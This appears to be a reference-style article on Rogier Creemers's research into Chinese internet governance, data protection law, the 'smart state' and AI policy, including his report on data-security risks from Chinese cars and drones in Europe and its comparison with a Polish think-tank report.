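- **Independence from other governments:** each state may control online activity within its borders, even if others object that it is violating universal rights such as free expression.
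- **Authority over companies and other private bodies:** governments should have the final say in running the internet. This conflicts with the "multistakeholder" model, in which engineers, businesses and civil society share decisions with governments.
- **Equality between states:** no country should dominate the internet, as China believes the United States does.

He traced the position partly to China's experience with foreign powers. After the First World War, the victors gave Germany's former concessions in Shandong to Japan, although China had supported the Allies. Many Chinese concluded that the great powers used international law only when it suited them. Western support for the Tiananmen protests in 1989 added a more specific fear that foreign governments wanted to bring down the Party.

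China could not achieve sovereignty through diplomacy alone, so it also changed its own laws and industries. Creemers grouped these efforts into three strategies. Territorialisation means keeping data and online activity within China's borders or filtering what crosses them, as the Great Firewall does with foreign websites. Indigenisation means replacing foreign technology with Chinese products. A Party journal reported in 2014 that about 96 percent of operating systems and 82 percent of servers in China came from abroad. The third strategy is investment in research, education and technology companies.

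China had considerable success in controlling content, and by 2017 foreign companies produced only a handful of its 100 most popular apps. But in 2020 its operating systems and semiconductors were still far behind, and some of the state's investment funds had disappointed. Government support for Chinese companies also angered China's trading partners. Creemers's three categories are useful because they connect measures that lawyers, diplomats and economists might otherwise study separately. They do not prove that officials followed a single plan, and Creemers himself noted that Chinese interests often conflicted.

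China also compromised when it had something to gain. From 2001 to 2009 it boycotted conferences of ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names, partly because Taiwan's government took part as an equal. It returned after ICANN agreed to call Taiwan "Chinese Taipei" and to speed up the introduction of domain names in Chinese characters.

According to an undated author note at The Portobello Bookshop, Creemers is preparing a book on China in global cyberspace. Leiden University's list of his publications, which ends in 2023, does not include the book.

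### Data protection and cybersecurity

Creemers first wrote about data protection as part of his account of internet control. In *Cyber China* he noted that the first internet measure of the Xi period was a decision on protecting online information, which the legislature's Standing Committee issued in December 2012. He saw it as part of an implicit bargain in which the state offered people protection from fraud and abuse in return for their loyalty.

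Two much broader laws took effect in 2021, and his article *China's Emerging Data Protection Framework* examined the new system the following year. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) deals with harm to individuals. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal information, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what a company holds about them. The Data Security Law (DSL) deals with harm to the country and covers all kinds of data, including industrial records that don't identify anyone. Officials must classify data by its importance, and the most sensitive kinds get the strictest protection. Companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or police.

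Both laws fit Creemers's earlier arguments. The DSL's restriction on foreign requests is a clear example of territorialisation. The PIPL applies to government bodies as well as companies, but agencies do not need consent for work within their legal duties. If an agency breaks the rules, its superiors or the regulator can order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible. The law thus treats misuse of data by the state largely as a matter of discipline within the government, much as Creemers described lawsuits against officials. Determining how often regulators act against agencies, or whether they mostly pursue companies, would require enforcement records.

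China's leadership also counts hostile ideas and dependence on foreign technology as cybersecurity threats, alongside hacking. Its security policy has been hard to tell apart from its industrial policy. In 2014, days after the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, China barred government offices from buying computers with Windows 8. The banking regulator wanted 75 percent of the technology in financial institutions to be "secure and controllable" by 2019, and foreign companies protested that they would have to hand over source code.

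Creemers published two articles on Chinese cybersecurity in 2023. *The Chinese Conception of Cybersecurity* is, according to its subtitle, a "genealogy" of the concept, its institutions and its rules. *Cybersecurity Law and Regulation in China* is subtitled "Securing the Smart State", which links cybersecurity to his largest research project.

### The smart state

"Smart state" is Creemers's name for a Chinese government that uses data and digital technology to administer more effectively. The idea grew out of a problem he had examined in earlier work, the gap between what Beijing orders and what local officials do. In *Cyber China* he had suggested that data could help central leaders rely less on local officials for information, especially when it came from private companies with no ties to those officials. He also saw two risks for the leadership. Beijing would have fewer excuses for not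 knowing about local abuses, and the people in charge of the data could become dangerously powerful.

This argument is weaker if data moves poorly between agencies, which was a weak point of the social credit system. Local officials can also neglect a digital system or enter false information, just as they could with paper reports. Legal texts set out who must share data with whom, but researchers have to study government offices directly to learn whether they comply.

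In 2023 Creemers edited *The Emergence of China's Smart State* with Straton Papagianneas and Adam Knight. He wrote the introduction, and he and Jamie Horsley wrote a profile of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency had changed a great deal since his first article on it. It had begun as an office without its own staff, and the Personal Information Protection Law made it the national coordinator of personal data protection.

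Creemers (2025) returned to data law, and also covered online platforms, in an article for the Dutch law journal *Ars Aequi*. He wrote it for a series on law outside the West, and presented China's technology rules as part of a broader culture of government. He argued that the rules reflect the leadership's interests and worldview, but that regulators are also trying to solve problems that governments face everywhere.

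## Policy reports and public comment on data security and AI

### Chinese cars and drones in Europe

Creemers has also used his knowledge of Chinese law to advise the Dutch government. In April 2025 he and John Lee published a report for the China Knowledge Network, which the foreign ministry funds to give all Dutch ministries access to China specialists. Lee directs the consultancy East West Futures, was previously a senior analyst at MERICS, and has worked for the Australian foreign and defence departments.

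By then the United States had restricted sales of Chinese connected cars. A city councillor in The Hague wanted an investigation into the spying risk from BYD vehicles used in a municipal transport service for disabled and elderly people.

For *Evaluating Data Security in Chinese Drones and Smart Vehicles* (2025), Creemers and Lee read the Chinese laws under which officials might demand data from a manufacturer. They then examined the carmakers BYD and Nio and the drone maker DJI, which has about 70 percent of the world market. They relied on technical standards, company statements, other people's audits and conversations with researchers, and did not test products themselves.

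Creemers and Lee considered the risk from the PIPL negligible. It protects people in China, and applies to companies abroad only if they serve or analyse people there, so officials could not use it to demand data about a Dutch driver. They were less sure about the DSL, which lets law enforcement and national security bodies demand data after "strict approval procedures" but does not specify whether that includes data stored abroad. They rated the current risk as low and advised the government to keep watching how China filled in the details.

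The public debate has mostly been about another law, the National Intelligence Law. Its Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Creemers and Lee pointed out that the law sets a clear penalty only for obstruction, not for refusing to help, and that cooperation must be "according to law". But they did not expect these limits to protect a company in a serious dispute, because China has no independent court that could enforce them.

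In their view, politics restrains the intelligence services more than law does. BYD employs over 700,000 people in China, and rich countries would shut out Chinese cars almost immediately if they found systematic spying. Drone makers have less economic and political weight, so this political restraint protects DJI less.

A less familiar rule could help Chinese hackers more directly. Since 2021, companies active in China, including European ones, have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which is usually too soon to have fixed them. According to research that Creemers and Lee cited from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the information then reaches China's spy agency, the Ministry of State Security. Creemers and Lee could not determine how much this increased the risk to Dutch data, because little is public about how the system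 works.

The case studies found no obvious back doors. BYD relies heavily on Western suppliers in Europe, and Amazon delivers its software updates. BYD's European chief executive said that no data would leave Europe, although the company's privacy policy allows transfers to China that comply with EU law.

The evidence on Nio came from Project Lion Cage, in which researchers in Norway monitored a single car, an ES8. Over seven months the car made more than 200,000 DNS requests, which devices use to look up the address of a server. Almost 90 percent of them led to China. Most were related to simple downloads, mainly by the map system checking for new versions. The car also kept downloading one unencrypted file from a server in Beijing, and the researchers could not work out what it was for.

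One of the privacy weaknesses they found was due to European rules. The EU requires tyre-pressure sensors, and those in the Nio broadcast a fixed number, so anyone with basic equipment could track the car.

American and European organisations, including the Idaho National Laboratory and the German testing company TÜV SÜD, had already audited DJI several times. None of the audits found unauthorised transfers to unexpected recipients, but one from 2018 found that DJI's apps contacted servers in mainland China and Hong Kong, and sent flight logs as plain text when users chose to upload them.

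Creemers and Lee concluded that these weaknesses were typical of such products, whoever made them. They therefore recommended against banning Chinese cars or setting separate rules for them on data-security grounds. They said regulators should normally accept any car that met the EU's cybersecurity requirements, whatever its maker's nationality, and take extra measures only against particular brands or models that raised concern. Regulators could, for example, repeat the hacking tests themselves, require cars to switch off certain sensors near military sites, or set special rules for vehicles that carry senior officials.

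### The limits of the tests

This evidence is limited for a decision about a whole industry. Lion Cage studied one car, a 2018 model, and could not read its encrypted traffic. Creemers and Lee had no comparable test of a BYD car and relied largely on certificates and BYD's own statements. A Chinese testing firm, ATIC, appears to have handled BYD's European certification, with staff working under European companies such as TÜV SÜD. Creemers and Lee acknowledged that the Chinese government could put pressure on such firms.

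Software updates are a bigger problem. An audit can establish what a car or drone does with its current software, but the manufacturer can later replace that software remotely. One of the Lion Cage researchers told Creemers and Lee that Amazon probably did not inspect the code in Nio's updates. Chinese security services could therefore add their own code without Nio or Amazon noticing.

The political argument also has a gap. Fear of losing export markets is a good reason for China not to spy through millions of cars, since someone would probably find out. It is a weaker deterrent against a brief operation targeting one official's car, or in a war, when China might have lost those markets anyway.

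### The case for stricter rules

Paulina Uznańska's *Smartphones on Wheels* gave much more weight to the possibility of war than Creemers and Lee's report did. She wrote it for the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), a think tank in Warsaw, and published it in December 2025, eight months after theirs. She warned that China might use connected cars for spying or sabotage in a crisis, and that data from European roads could reach Russia.

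Uznańska also worked from Chinese laws and technical standards. Creemers and Lee found China's strict rules on what cars may record partly reassuring, because they pushed manufacturers to build secure products. Uznańska instead treated the rules as evidence of how dangerous Chinese officials thought the cars were. China's standards agency had warned that foreign-made vehicles brought "potential and incalculable security risks". Until Tesla passed a Chinese data-security test in April 2024, its cars faced informal bans near government buildings, some airports and places that Xi Jinping was due to visit.

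She wanted the EU to introduce its own security certificate for carmakers. If the member states could not agree, she thought a smaller group of countries should go ahead with common standards. She also argued that a requirement to use European IT services would bring business to Europe.

The two reports describe the Nio test very differently. According to OSW, about 90 percent of the car's outgoing communications went to China, including voice commands and location data. Creemers and Lee specify that the figure is a share of address lookups, so it does not measure how much data left the car. The researchers identified only one request of the type normally used to send data, which makes the result weak evidence of spying.

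Uznańska's point about war is stronger, because testing how a car behaves now cannot address it. She also noted that many European governments could not regularly check what the cars were sending. Creemers and Lee also wanted regulators to have the staff and skills to run their own tests. Both reports favoured higher standards for all manufacturers, and neither proposed a general ban. They differed mainly on whether the EU's existing tests were good enough to be the default.

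The question has become more pressing as sales have grown. Creemers and Lee used an estimate that Chinese brands had 3.1 percent of Western Europe's new car market in the first half of 2024, and OSW put their share of the European market at 6.1 percent for 2025. Poland's defence ministry told OSW that it was preparing to limit the entry of Chinese-made vehicles to protected military areas. This fits both reports, since Creemers and Lee had also suggested special rules for sensitive places.

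### China's AI plan

Creemers has written about Chinese AI policy since July 2017, when the State Council issued the AI development plan that he helped to translate. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a DigiChina article with his three fellow translators, Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot" because it lacked the single clear objective of the Moon landing. He compared it to a child's list for Santa Claus, with little explanation of how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He thought officials had included some passages only to keep other parts of the bureaucracy happy.

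He still took the plan seriously, because China's leaders had put political capital into it and would back it with considerable resources. But he thought foreign observers paid too much attention to its military side. The leaders mainly wanted help with domestic problems, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population, traffic in big cities and unaccountable officials.

He traced the plan to the Party's principal contradiction, which at the time was between people's material needs and China's lagging productivity. Xi changed the principal contradiction less than three months later, which made that part of the explanation out of date.

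The results so far do not settle whether Creemers was right about the plan's vagueness. In August 2026, *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race*, from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reported that China had been catching up with the United States in AI models and infrastructure. It attributed this partly to Chinese companies finding their own ways to cope with a shortage of computing power, so China's progress does not prove that the plan worked.

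### Ideology and AI

Creemers looked more closely at the beliefs behind the State Council's 2017 AI plan in an essay for *The AI Powered State* (2020), a collection from the British innovation foundation Nesta. He argued that Party ideology was the best guide to how China's leaders would steer AI. They wanted it for economic growth, national security and the management of society. In one paragraph of the plan, the State Council promised both better public services and early warning of social unrest.

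Creemers explained in the Nesta essay that the Party believes society follows objective laws, or *guilü*, as nature does. After Mao's death, Chinese scientists such as Qian Xuesen, a founder of the country's nuclear programme, used systems theory to study how society worked and how the state might control it. In this view, the government can repair society like a machine if it has enough information, which AI finally seemed to offer.

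Creemers foresaw two obstacles. The first was a lack of good data. Companies did not want to share theirs, and the government's was often poor because officials had long had reasons to falsify or abuse it. The second was the Party's monopoly on political decisions. A system that learned and decided for itself would weaken that monopoly, particularly in the courts, but if officials had to approve every decision, the old failings of the bureaucracy would remain. His concern here was the Party's authority, and he did not discuss whether humans might lose control of AI.

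Patchy data-sharing in the social credit system supports Creemers's doubts about data. In 2023 the government set up a National Data Administration, partly to develop data markets, so it evidently still saw room for improvement.

The argument about ideology is weaker. Slower growth, an ageing population and a shortage of rural doctors would give almost any government a reason to invest in AI. Creemers himself observed that Silicon Valley shared the Party's faith in technical solutions to social problems, which suggests that this faith does not depend on Leninism. Ideology better explains why the Party would resist letting machines make political decisions than why it would invest in AI.

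### Rules for algorithms

On 27 August 2021 the CAC published draft rules on the algorithms that companies use to recommend content, set prices and direct delivery drivers. DigiChina translated the draft and asked Creemers, Triolo and Helen Toner for their views. In *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Creemers noted that the rules did not cover the government's own algorithms. Like the PIPL, they gave people more rights as consumers and workers without giving them strong rights against the state.

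He also saw a new kind of content control in the draft. The authorities had long removed some information and published their own, but there was now so much information online that the order in which people saw it mattered more. The draft would require companies to register any algorithm that could influence public opinion.

Yet the maximum fine for ordinary violations was only 30,000 yuan, or about 4,600 dollars, because of a 1996 limit on fines in ministry rules. Creemers expected the maximum to rise soon. The final rules, which took effect in March 2022 according to the Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest*, raised it to 100,000 yuan, though that is still trivial for a company like Alibaba.

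In a September interview with the journalist Kevin Schoenmakers (2021), *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*, Creemers said he thought the algorithm rules would be put into law "in the not-too-distant future", perhaps through the consumer protection law. Chinese regulators often start with weak ministry rules as a warning to companies and later put them into a law with much larger penalties, as they had with data protection. The 2022 version of the algorithm rules was still a set of agency rules.

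In the same interview, he described the draft as part of what he called "The Great Rectification", a wider campaign to end the special treatment of technology companies. Chinese contacts had told him three or four years earlier that the government was waiting until these companies were strong enough to withstand regulation. He said agencies also wanted bigger budgets and more prestige, and that once one had acted, the others did not want to seem idle. This account usefully corrects his more ideological work by explaining a major policy change largely through timing and bureaucratic rivalry.

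### Risk control, industry and competition

In 2023 Creemers reviewed *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng. Zeng argued that China's AI strategy came largely from below, as local governments worked with companies and researchers to turn vague central instructions into their own plans. Creemers found this convincing but too stark. He described policy as a "call and response" between Beijing and the localities, and doubted that Zeng's account would continue to hold, because digital policy was becoming more centralised.

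He also wrote that if China and the United States were in an AI race, it was "only just getting under way", because many applications were still immature. That description is out of date, given how far Chinese models had caught up by 2026.

Creemers set out his broadest view of Chinese AI policy in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. His comments are undated, but he refers to "new productive forces", a phrase Xi introduced in September 2023, so he probably wrote them that autumn or later. He and Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS each discussed four translated texts: a white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a deputy science minister, a report of a State Council meeting on rural development, and an academic article on ChatGPT and national security. Creemers drew three conclusions from them.

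The first was that risk control takes priority, especially when AI might threaten the Party's rule or national security. The government sets the rules, and companies bear much of the responsibility for following them. This fits the strict controls on political content. It is less convincing for AI as a whole, because the CAC had already backed away from its strict draft rules on generative AI, and in 2026 MERICS judged that Beijing considered the spread of AI worth the risks.

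Second, Creemers expected China to use AI to modernise its older industries instead of abandoning them. Later policy has confirmed this. Kong and Li (2026) reported in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* that the recommendations for China's next five-year plan included an "AI+ Initiative" to bring the technology into every sector.

His third conclusion, which followed from the second, was that as China moved into more advanced products, it would compete more directly with Western economies and political tensions would grow. Electric cars are one example, and MERICS warned in 2026 that European companies could face similar competition in robotics.

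Export controls have added to the tension. In Kalavinka Advisors' interview *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, which appears to date from early 2024, Creemers described how Washington had gradually restricted the Dutch company ASML's sales of chip-making machines to China. He warned that the controls could speed up Chinese progress, because companies such as Huawei now needed a domestic chip industry they had previously been able to ignore, but he expected China to find ASML's technology very hard to reproduce. Both points still looked reasonable in August 2026, when BOFIT reported that computing power was scarce in China but that companies were innovating to work around the shortage.

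Creemers told the same interviewer that he saw no prospect of a comprehensive global system for governing digital technology in the foreseeable future. He also thought that "much of the current doomsaying" would prove unfounded, though he was answering a question about AI-generated content and trust in what people see online, not about the dangers of AI in general.

### Comments in the press

Creemers also comments on Chinese AI in the news. He spoke to CNN in February 2026 about Seedance 2.0, a video-generating model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and to France 24 about a Chinese supercomputer. These comments reach far more people than his reports, but journalists usually have room for only a sentence or two and leave out the evidence.

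In March 2025 he spoke to *Times Higher Education* about how Chinese universities and companies work together on AI. Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers in Times Higher Education* (2025) quotes him as saying that a Chinese company is "expected to support the government in the realisation of its development goals". But in the report on cars and drones a month later, he and Lee wrote that the central authorities had often struggled to get data from businesses, and that a legal duty to help the intelligence services did not guarantee that a company would do so.
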